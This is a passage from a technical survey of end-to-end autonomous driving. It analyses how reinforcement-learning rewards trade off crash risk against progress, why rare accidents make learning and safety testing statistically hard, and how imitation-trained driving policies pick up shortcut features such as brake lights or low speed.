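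In all nine reward functions, arriving earned more than crashing halfway, so they still favor perfect driving by a policy capable of it. The fault matters for policies that can't avoid all crashes, because the reward then determines how much risk is worth taking.

The calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. It also depends on assumed speeds and distances, although Knox and colleagues expect other assumptions to give the same overall picture. It covers rewards published up to 2020 and does not measure how often the trained policies crashed. One of the seven rewards was designed for the rally game of Jaritz and colleagues, so public-road standards are not a fair test of it.

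### Calculating the break-even crash rate

A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To find out how much risk it accepts, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Writing G for the return of a drive, the two options are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

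Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

Suppose staying parked returns 0, arriving returns 10 and crashing returns −90. Driving then has the same expected return as staying parked when the probability of arriving is p = 90/100 = 0.9, or nine arrivals for every crash. If the crashed trip ends halfway, that is one crash per 9.5 trip lengths, or one every 95 kilometres for ten-kilometre trips. A policy that crashes less often than this gets a higher expected return by driving than by staying parked.

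When crashing earns more reward than staying parked, p is negative, and driving earns more than parking however often the car crashes. For Toromanoff's reward, p is (25 − 599)/(1,200 − 599), or about −0.96.

Only two of the nine rewards gave a positive p. The reward for crossing junctions with a blocked view broke even at one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The reward for driving through crowds of pedestrians, which had a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed, broke even at one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

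For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age, which comes to roughly one crash every 2,000 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

This comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre of crowded junctions is more dangerous than an average kilometre of driving. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

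Matching the drunk teenagers' crash rate on ten-kilometre trips would take about 199.5 arrivals per crash. By the formula, the reward function would require this only if the return for crashing were about −1,995 instead of −90, with the returns for parking and arriving unchanged.

### The rewards of three recent systems

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward for CaRL partly in response to such problems. CaRL is a privileged policy that drives from an exact bird's-eye map. Its reward at each step is

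rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, so a whole route is worth 100. Each pₜ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and ∏ means that the factors are multiplied together. A serious infraction ends the drive. T is a final deduction of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 for everything else.

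CLEAR, the camera-based system that corrects an imitated plan, takes its reward from CaRL:

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − P

P does the same job as T, but Shi and colleagues do not give its value.

DriveRL, the privileged teacher in Xiaomi EV's DriveZero, has a different kind of reward:

rₜ = hₜ + (1 − dₜ) × (gₜ + (1/110) × ∏qₜ,ₖ)

Here hₜ is the penalty for a serious event. A new collision gives −1, and leaving the road gives a base value of −2, adjusted for speed. dₜ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise. gₜ is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 metres of the goal. The six scores qₜ,ₖ, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, distance from the centreline, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A practice drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect scores at every step add up to 1.

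The published values are enough to apply the test to CaRL and DriveRL. The DriveRL calculation below assumes that a parked car gets full marks on all six scores, which seems plausible if it is in the middle of a lane and no one is approaching.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrive | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 25 | 599 | 1,200 | None: driving always earns more |
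| CaRL | 0 | 50 − 1 = 49 | 100 | None: driving always earns more |
| DriveRL | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | One crash per 3.5 trip lengths |

CaRL's reward fails the test by almost the same margin as Toromanoff's. CLEAR's also fails if P is 1, and would fail at any value below 50. DriveRL's passes the basic comparison, with p = 1.5/2 = 0.75, but its break-even crash rate is still very high. At 36 kilometres per hour, a 22-second trip covers 220 metres, so the car would break even at one crash every 770 metres. If a parked car scored lower than assumed, the break-even crash rate would be even higher.

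Multiplying the reward terms prevents a very smooth ride from making up for driving too close to the car in front, as it could if the terms were added. A time-to-collision score near zero removes nearly all of that step's reward, however comfortable the ride. But the rewards from different steps are still added together, so a car that crashes keeps the reward from its earlier steps.

Ending the drive does add to the cost of a crash, because the car loses the rest of the route. In CaRL, this makes the cost depend on where the crash happens. A crash after 10% of the route leaves the car with 9 points instead of 100, while a crash after 90% leaves it with 89. The same collision costs 91 points near the start and 11 near the end, although it would hurt the people involved just as much. (These figures leave out discounting, as Knox and colleagues' do.)

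CaRL does much better on the other criticism, reward shaping. Its reward does not include a target speed or position computed by a hand-written planner. A car cannot gain points by standing at traffic lights, because the reward is only for progress and the total cannot exceed 100. DriveRL's reward is more mixed because it includes a score for staying near the centreline, which still specifies how the car should drive.

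The simpler reward also seems to work better in large-scale training. Jaeger and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with Roach's reward and with their own, CaRL's, using 256 and then 1,024 samples for each update of the network. With the larger number of samples, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 under Roach's reward and rose from 21 to 38 under CaRL's. The best scores, 34 and 38, are close, so the new reward hardly improves driving by itself. Its advantage is that it made much larger training runs possible, and the final policy scored 64.

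A reward can also omit something that matters. DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi EV added one, and the rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six scores on the nuPlan benchmark also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations. Choosing a reward by benchmark score alone would therefore mean leaving the red-light term out.

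Because DriveZero's camera student copies DriveRL's paths, it may also pick up any tolerance for risk in them.

### Would a heavier penalty just stop the car?

Raising the penalty for crashes can discourage a policy from driving at all early in training, when it crashes almost every time it moves. Suppose it covers 2% of a route before hitting something. Under CaRL's reward it earns 2 − 1 = 1, slightly better than staying parked. If the crash penalty T were 50, it would earn −48, and the quickest way to improve would be to stop driving. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small for this reason. Very large penalties for rare events also make the estimated returns noisier.

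Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they don't accept that it justifies a lenient reward. The largest workable penalty depends on how well the policy currently drives, but the acceptable risk to the public does not. They propose setting the true penalty according to the real-world risk, starting training with a much smaller penalty, and raising it to the true value as the policy improves. Once it reaches that value, the early leniency no longer affects which policy is best.

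They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, as CLEAR does. Before reinforcement learning, its imitation-trained model completed about 21% of the average test route. If we ignore the soft penalties, driving would remain a better option than parking for such a policy until the crash penalty reached around 20. That is well below the 50 needed to pass the test, but far above 1.

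This answer is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They left learning from a properly strict reward to future research, and CaRL and DriveRL both use a crash penalty of 1. Some other methods avoid having to choose a penalty by limiting how often crashes may happen.

A car can also learn to stand still without heavy penalties. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with Roach's reward and the larger updates, the policy stood still on many routes because it was already earning high rewards for its position and direction. They also describe an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Since it gave no reward for progress, a car could do no better than stand still in traffic that reacts to it. The policy trained with this reward learned to drive only because its designers also trained it to imitate humans, and because the recorded traffic in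 its simulator would run into a stationary car.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can do Knox and colleagues' tests with only arithmetic, before any training starts. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a more systematic framework for validating rewards. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, automates part of the work with a model checker, a program that looks for violations of a stated rule in every state a formal model can reach.

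Gu first describes the reward as an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. While the car drives normally, separate totals for safety, progress and comfort all grow. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to an unsafe state, in which the safety total falls and the other two stop growing. The model checker UPPAAL then examines this automaton together with a model of the car, the road and the other vehicles. One of the rules it can check is that, whenever the car is in the unsafe state,

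w₁ × safety + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × progress ≤ 0

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the three totals. If the rule holds, no amount of earlier progress or comfort can make up for unsafe driving. This is precisely the kind of trade that CaRL's reward allows, because there a car that crashes keeps the points for the distance it has covered.

While choosing weights for an ordinary reward function, Gu used these checks to find that some weights let the accumulated reward for progress exceed the penalty for unsafe situations. The checks took less than 20 seconds, so a designer could run them after every change to the weights and catch such mistakes without waiting for a training run.

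Gu's experiment covered a single left turn at one simulated junction, with obstacles that followed fixed paths. Exhaustive searches grow quickly with the size of the model. When Gu earlier used the same tools to compute safe driving strategies, the time needed rose exponentially with the length of the drive, so checking a reward over a whole city route may not be feasible. The program also checks only the rules written down for it, so a reward with no term for red lights could pass if none of those rules covers them.

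Gu's model has no camera, but this matters less for checking a reward than for checking a policy. Even when a policy receives only images, the simulator can calculate the reward from the exact positions of the car and everything around it.

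## Why rare accidents are hard to learn from and to test for

Knox and colleagues want the crash penalty to match the real-world risk. This is statistically difficult because the car has fewer crashes to learn from as its driving improves, and the penalty has to grow for those few to make any difference. The shortage of crashes also makes it hard to test whether the finished car is safe enough.

### Large penalties and noisy returns

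Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analysed the problem with a simple reward. A drive that ends in an accident has a return of −r. Every other drive has a return between −1 and 1, depending on, for example, whether the car overtook a slow lorry and how smoothly. If a fraction p of all drives ends in an accident, accidents lower the expected return by about p × r.

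Accidents lower the average reward by their probability times the penalty r, so they have little effect on training when that product is tiny. Suppose a pushy driving policy completes one more overtake per 100 drives than a cautious one, and a completed overtake earns 2 more than an abandoned one. The pushy policy gains 0.02 per drive. If it also causes one extra accident per million drives and the penalty is 1,000, those accidents lower its average reward by only 0.001 per drive, so training favours the pushy policy. The penalty would have to exceed 20,000 to reverse this. In general, keeping the probability of an accident down to p requires r to be much larger than 1/p.

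But a large penalty makes returns very noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, which is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first of these, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The approximation holds when p is very small and r is at least 1/p. The variance is about 1/p when r = 1/p, and it grows with the square of r.

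Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest an accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹, or one accident per billion drives. With a penalty of 10/p = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the expected return by 10, which is enough to outweigh anything the car could gain by overtaking. The variance of the return is 10⁻⁹ × (10¹⁰)² = 10¹¹, a standard deviation of about 316,000. Averaging over n drives divides the variance by n, so estimating the average return to within about 1 takes around 100 billion drives.

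Smaller batches badly distort the estimated effect of accidents on the average return. Out of a thousand batches of a million drives each, about 999 contain no accident, and in those batches reckless driving appears to carry no penalty. In the remaining batch, a single accident lowers the average return by 10,000. Only the average over all thousand batches gives the correct figure of 10. Training also requires identifying which of the car's decisions to change, which is harder than estimating the average.

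The policy-gradient methods described earlier reduce noise by comparing each return with a baseline, an estimate of the average return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because rare accidents also make the baseline hard to estimate. They add that a learner needs 1/p drives on average to encounter one accident. They propose leaving safety to a planner that training does not alter.

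The mathematics is right, but it assumes that drives occur at their natural frequency and that only an accident reveals danger. Many rewards, such as DriveRL's time-to-collision score, also penalise near misses, which are much more common than accidents. This helps with the noise but carries the usual risk of reward shaping. The policy learns to avoid whatever the designer counted as a near miss, which may not cover every way of crashing.

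Current research policies also have far more than one accident per billion drives. RAD's policy collided in about 9% of its test scenes, so it had plenty of crashes to learn from. The difficulty the lemma describes appears later, as policies become safer. Unless the designer changes how the simulator samples drives, each further tenfold cut in the accident rate takes at least ten times as many drives to learn. Even Gigapixel's 25 billion training steps would make only 100 million drives of 250 steps each, and at p = 10⁻⁹ those would probably contain no accident.

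### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, extend this analysis to deep learning in general, including imitation learning and image recognition. They divide the training data into normal events and rare, safety-critical ones, and suppose that the normal events contribute nothing, on average, to the direction in which the weights should change. Normal events still add noise. If training ignored them, the estimated direction would be the same on average but much steadier:

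variance with all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical events only

Here ρ is the share of critical events in the data. If it is one in a million, using all the data makes the estimate at least a million times noisier. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the power of ten, but it is the same 1/ρ. The inequality also requires that the size of an event's contribution is unrelated to whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to random.

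The assumption about normal events is doubtful for a complete driving policy, which learns from these events to stay in its lane and make progress. It is more plausible for the part of the reward that concerns safety.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) provide experimental evidence that rare accidents are hard to learn from in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car, and rewarded it whenever the car crashed. The network made no progress when trained with PPO on all the data. The researchers then discarded every step without a danger of collision in the near future, which removed 99.3% of the data. When trained with the same algorithm on the remaining 0.7%, the network learned to cause crashes. It was learning to test a car rather than drive one, but driving policies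 are often trained with the same algorithm.

Deciding what data to discard is harder when training a driving policy. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that crashes alone would not be enough, because the policy also needs near misses in which it did the right thing. With a camera, the critical moment may be one in which the network misreads a harmless-looking image, so a filter based on vehicle positions and speeds could discard it.

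Rare events are also a problem for image recognition. According to Liu and Feng, normal examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the standard methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer critical events.

### 275 million miles without a death

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider a tester who wants to know whether a system fails with probability ε or 2ε. The worse system fails once in 1/(2ε) trials on average. In a much shorter test, neither system is likely to fail, so the tester can't tell them apart. The number of trials therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

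Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A car with exactly this rate would have a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe, the tester needs a run so long that a car at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

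(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even this figure is optimistic because it assumes a perfect run. With one death along the way, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles. A car ten times as safe as the average human driver would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of a death within the first 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer more ambitious questions, with the following results:

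| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

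(The last row gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing.)

Fatal accidents are the hardest to test for. A large fleet could drive enough miles to measure its crash and injury rates, and researchers could then estimate its death rate from those. But this estimate assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. A car that brakes well in ordinary traffic but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed could crash rarely but have an unusually high share of fatal crashes.

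The human benchmark also changes. American traffic deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that the human rate varies a great deal with driving conditions and that companies have an incentive to pick a rate that makes their vehicles look safer.

### What an update does to the evidence

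Koopman's first objection to the RAND calculation is that each software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. A change in the environment can do the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the testers drove.

The rule is especially demanding for end-to-end controllers. In a modular system, engineers can at least argue that a change to the parking software does not affect motorway braking, but retraining an end-to-end network may change weights that affect all of its behaviour. CLEAR's reinforcement stage, for instance, made the car much better at giving way and much worse with traffic signs. If RAND's imaginary fleet got a new version every month, it would drive about 1.8 million miles with each one. Even if no crashes occurred, that is barely enough to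 support a claim about crashes, and it is less than 1% of the distance needed for a claim about deaths.

Discarding all earlier test evidence each time the system changes would be too pessimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method for carrying evidence over, based on partial knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. If there are good reasons to think that the new version is no worse, the miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence of its safety. But for a retrained network, those reasons would have to come largely from further tests, which may also miss the rare failures.

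*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reply to the mileage argument. RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, includes this knowledge. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as a certain confidence that the failure rate is below a target, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that this could reduce the required miles to a feasible number if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

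This seems right, but it relies on the earlier evidence. The 2020 study suggests drawing that evidence from verified properties of the car's learning algorithms or of separate safety systems. An end-to-end camera controller by itself provides little evidence of either kind, so it would benefit less than a car with a well-understood emergency brake.

The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it intervened unnecessarily or missed a real danger. They found that these logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

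### Three detectors that rarely fail together

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that engineers can avoid most of this testing by building the driving system from modules. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Suppose a car has three vehicle detectors, and the system misses a vehicle only if all three miss it. If one detector's failures were completely unrelated to the others', the joint failure rate would be the product of the three rates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for a slight connection. They call detector 1 c-approximately independent of detector 2 if

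P(1 fails | 2 fails) ≤ c × P(1 fails)

With three detectors, each satisfying this condition relative to the ones before it, the joint failure rate is at most c³ times the product of the individual rates. If each detector fails once in a million cases and c is 1.1, the result is

1.1³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

Separate testing would take far fewer examples. By their formula, if none of the detectors fails on about 16 million test examples, the tester can be 95% confident that each one's failure rate is below 10⁻⁶. Showing a joint failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ directly would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples. An end-to-end controller has no separate detectors to test, so the tester needs the larger number.

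But the result depends almost entirely on c. Suppose low sun blinds all three detectors once in ten million cases. The joint failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷, about 75 billion times the calculated bound. Each detector could still have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, with glare causing only a tenth of its failures, so testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal the problem. When one detector fails, each of the others also fails at least 10% of the time, so c is at least 100,000 instead of 1.1.

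Measuring c would take so many examples that it would cancel the saving. To show that the third detector almost never fails when the first two have failed, the tester would need a few million cases in which both fail. At the assumed rates, collecting those cases would take more than 10¹⁸ examples. The tester therefore has to justify independence with engineering arguments about why the detectors fail.

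Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, examined the assumption on neural networks. Their motive was the cost of direct evidence. They estimated that testing a car's perception to a better-than-human standard in Germany would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling these would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's annual output. (The estimate includes several rough guesses, such as a demand that automated cars be at least ten times safer than people.)

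They trained image classifiers with different data, different designs and different starting weights, and measured how often the networks made mistakes on the same images. Even the most dissimilar networks had a correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For two detectors with the same failure rate p and correlation k, the joint failure rate is

p² + k × p(1 − p)

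At p = 10⁻⁶ and k = 0.6, the probability that both detectors fail is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the second detector would cut the failure rate by only about 40%, compared with a factor of a million if the two failed independently.

Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though it still fell well short of independence. These experiments used small academic datasets of letters, digits and simple objects, on which errors are far more common than one in a million. The figure of 0.60 may not apply to real detectors, but the experiments show that independence shouldn't be assumed without evidence.

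Mobileye's proposal relies on different kinds of sensor, such as camera and radar, whose errors are more likely to be independent than those of several networks reading the same image. A follow-up, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It argues that the sensors' errors should still be nearly independent if engineers count missed obstacles and false alarms separately. Heavy rain might, for example, hide a car from the camera but make the lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there.

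That may often be true, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that different sensors can reduce such common causes without eliminating them. It also gives the example, outside perception, of a slippery road, where the steering and the brakes may fail together, so a car that can't steer round an obstacle may also be unable to stop in time.

Even perfectly independent detectors would leave part of the car untested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound for the whole system is

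P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure rates) + P(system fails | all modules work)

They interpret the last term as events beyond the engineers' control, such as a burst tyre, and assume that it is close to zero. But it also covers hazards that no module handles, and cases where modules each meet their specification but together cause a crash. Showing by testing that this term is below one in a billion would require on the order of a billion trials of the complete car. Modules make it easier to find and fix known kinds of failure, but modular systems need whole-system tests too.

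### Making accidents common in a simulator

Simulators can also help, because they can produce dangerous situations more often than real roads do. In self-play, early copies of the policy drive badly and constantly get into dangerous situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves trained a policy this way, using exact vehicle positions instead of camera images. Self-play only works if the copies make roughly the same mistakes as real drivers. As the copies improve, dangerous situations become rare again unless the designer keeps some bad drivers in the simulation.

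Self-play doesn't show how often the car would crash on a real road, because the dangerous encounters don't occur at their natural frequency. Importance sampling corrects for this. The simulator makes dangerous events more common, and the tester gives each resulting crash a smaller weight:

weight = probability of the event in normal traffic / probability in the test

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one normal drive in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those cases. That is one crash per 100,000 drives, so a tester would need about ten million normal drives to observe 100 crashes. If the simulator stages the cut-in on half of all drives, 2,000 drives are enough. To correct for the staging, the tester weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000 again.

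Real traffic involves far more variables, and it is hard to choose in advance which events to make more common. Feng and colleagues used their method of discarding uneventful moments to train a neural network to make this choice. The network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle will make a hostile move, while the other vehicles drive normally.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary testing took 190 million drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method took about 91,000 drives, roughly 2,100 times fewer, and reproduced the same crash rate. The researchers then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, which took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, instead of an estimated 20 million or more on each.

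This handles the problem of sample size very well, but Feng and colleagues call the estimate "unbiased" only relative to their simulated normal traffic. Suppose real drivers cut in on one drive in 1,000, instead of one in 10,000 as in the example above. The estimated crash rate would be ten times too low, and more test drives would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A hazard missing from the traffic model, such as a child running into the road, would not be included in the estimate.

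The track tests also left out most of what makes a camera-based car hard to test. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them in camera images. Its driving software was modular, and the tests did not vary the weather. The tests demonstrate a fast way to check how a car responds to dangerous manoeuvres when it is given the other vehicles' positions.

Later work has tried to make the simulated accidents more realistic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), simulated drivers sometimes overlook another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. The researchers adjusted the frequency of these lapses until the rate, types and locations of crashes matched police data from Michigan. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the calibration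 assumes that doubling the frequency of a lapse doubles the crashes it causes. This is a reasonable approximation while lapses are rare, but it could fail for crashes that require two drivers to make a mistake at the same moment.

A simulation can match real crash totals and still produce unrealistic individual crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes how existing simulations distort both the mix of crash types and road users' behavior before a collision.

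For an end-to-end camera controller, the simulator would also have to reproduce low sun, wet roads and dirty lenses about as often as they occur, and its images would have to cause errors in the network about as often as real ones do. Police records can't supply these frequencies, because they describe the crashes of human drivers, who are unlikely to mistake a patch of reflected sunlight for a stationary car, as Toromanoff's encoder did.

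## Which features of the image the controller relies on

A driving policy can choose the right action for the wrong reason. If every stop sign in the training images has a hedge behind it, the policy may learn to stop for hedges. Tests on similar streets will not reveal the mistake, and it may not show until the car reaches a new town where stop signs and hedges no longer appear together. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They also call it causal confusion when the policy relies on an input that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not a reason for it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a paper on driving models that combine vision and language, treats the two terms as equivalent.

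### A brake light on the dashboard

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to copy a human driver from images taken inside the car. One gets the whole image, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other gets the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings, but only the network trained with the dashboard covered drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

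This shortcut can score well in an open-loop test and still fail in closed loop. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten images per second, or 600 in total, and a light visible in each image shows whether the brake was on a tenth of a second earlier. If the driver brakes once, for three seconds, a policy that copies the light is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops, so it gets 99.7% of the images right. In closed loop, the same policy never brakes, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the policy brakes.

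The brake light predicts the driver's next action because people usually keep doing what they were doing a tenth of a second ago. When a human drives, the light also reflects the human's reasons for braking, but when the network drives, it reflects only the network's own previous action.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed a symbol showing the player's previous action on each image, then trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the symbol. In Pong, the networks trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when they played.

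They also cite an experiment in which Wang and others trained simulated drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A version that received the car's own recent path matched held-out recordings of driving better than one that did not, but it drove worse. It covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the results varied widely.

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some researchers instead attribute such failures to the distribution shift that a policy causes by acting on its own outputs. This overlaps with the shortcut explanation, because the shortcut does no harm until the policy's actions change its inputs. The paper concludes that the problem remains a hazard of imitation learning, whatever it is called. Most known cases have needed their own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on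 another.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA, again with imitation learning. A program with privileged data drove around one simulated town, and a network learned to copy it from a single forward image, the car's speed and a route instruction. The recordings contain long waits at red lights, and a car that is stationary in one image is nearly always stationary in the next. The network therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the car had stopped, it sometimes never started again, which the paper calls the inertia problem.

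The network performed worse when trained on more data. On empty roads in a new town with new weather, it completed 90.7% of its drives after training on 10 hours of recordings, but 55.3% after training on 100 hours. The share of drives that ran out of time, including those where the car stopped and never restarted, rose from 4% to 42%. All the recordings came from the same town, so the extra 90 hours added many more ordinary moments, including time spent waiting, but little variety.

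In the training town, the two versions had almost equal success rates, at 97.3% and 96.3%. A developer who tested only there would have had no reason to prefer the smaller data set. The effect of the extra data varied, and in the new town with familiar weather it slightly improved the success rate, from 66.0% to 72.3%.

Results in the training town were also misleading for red lights. With 100 hours of data instead of 10, the car crossed fewer lights on red in the training town (27% against 47%) but more in the new town with new weather (78% against 64%). Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data.

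A partial remedy was to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This encourages the image layers to pick up visual signs of when a car should be moving, such as free space ahead or a green light. In the new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

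A more general approach is to correct for the situations in which an input usually occurs. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, base their method on a formula from causal statistics called backdoor adjustment. Applied to the stopped car, it is

P(go | do(stopped)) = Σ_c P(go | stopped, c) × P(c)

Here c is the context, such as a red light or a clear road, and do(stopped) means that someone has stopped the car regardless of the context. Suppose 95% of the images recorded while the car is stopped show a red light, where the driver never sets off, and 5% show a clear road, where the driver always does. A network that relies on speed alone learns to set off with a probability of 5%. If 80% of all images show a clear road, the adjusted probability of setting off is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8, or 80%, so being stopped is no longer a reason to stay stopped.

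The correction works only if the list of contexts includes whatever explains the driver's behaviour. Tang and colleagues' network learns a dictionary of typical contexts from data, and they report that it performs better on tests designed to induce causal confusion. But a learned dictionary may omit the context that explains the behaviour, and an engineer cannot easily check it for gaps.

### What trial and error can correct

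Reinforcement learning would eliminate De Haan's brake-light policy. The policy would never brake, so it would hit the car in front and get a lower return than a policy that braked for it. Gao and colleagues use this argument to justify the reinforcement stage of RAD, and *MindDrive* (2025) uses it for a vision-language controller trained by driving in CARLA.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy relies on the same principle. They train one network that can ignore any chosen combination of its input factors. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n factors, so ten factors give 1,024. The network then acts in the environment using different combinations, and the returns show which inputs it should use. A combination that includes the brake light but leaves out the pedestrian would soon earn low returns.

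RAD's results are consistent with the argument, since its policy collided less often after reinforcement learning. But Gao and colleagues measured collisions, not which inputs the policy relied on, so the improvement could have other causes. Another of their experiments suggests that closed-loop practice exposes a bad shortcut only if the reward penalises its consequences. When they kept the practice but removed the penalty for hitting moving road users, the policy collided in 23.8% of the scenes, about as many as with imitation alone.

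Trial and error also cannot break a correlation that holds throughout the simulator. Let C be a real reason to brake, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and let F be a feature that the simulator always draws with it, such as one particular jacket. If F appears exactly when C does, a policy that brakes for F and a policy that brakes for C take the same actions in every training drive. Their expected returns, written J, are therefore equal:

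J(π_F) = J(π_C)

More training in the same simulator does not help, because both policies earn the same reward there. Scripted traffic can cause the same problem. If simulated drivers always slow down before they turn, a policy can learn to treat any car that keeps its speed as going straight.

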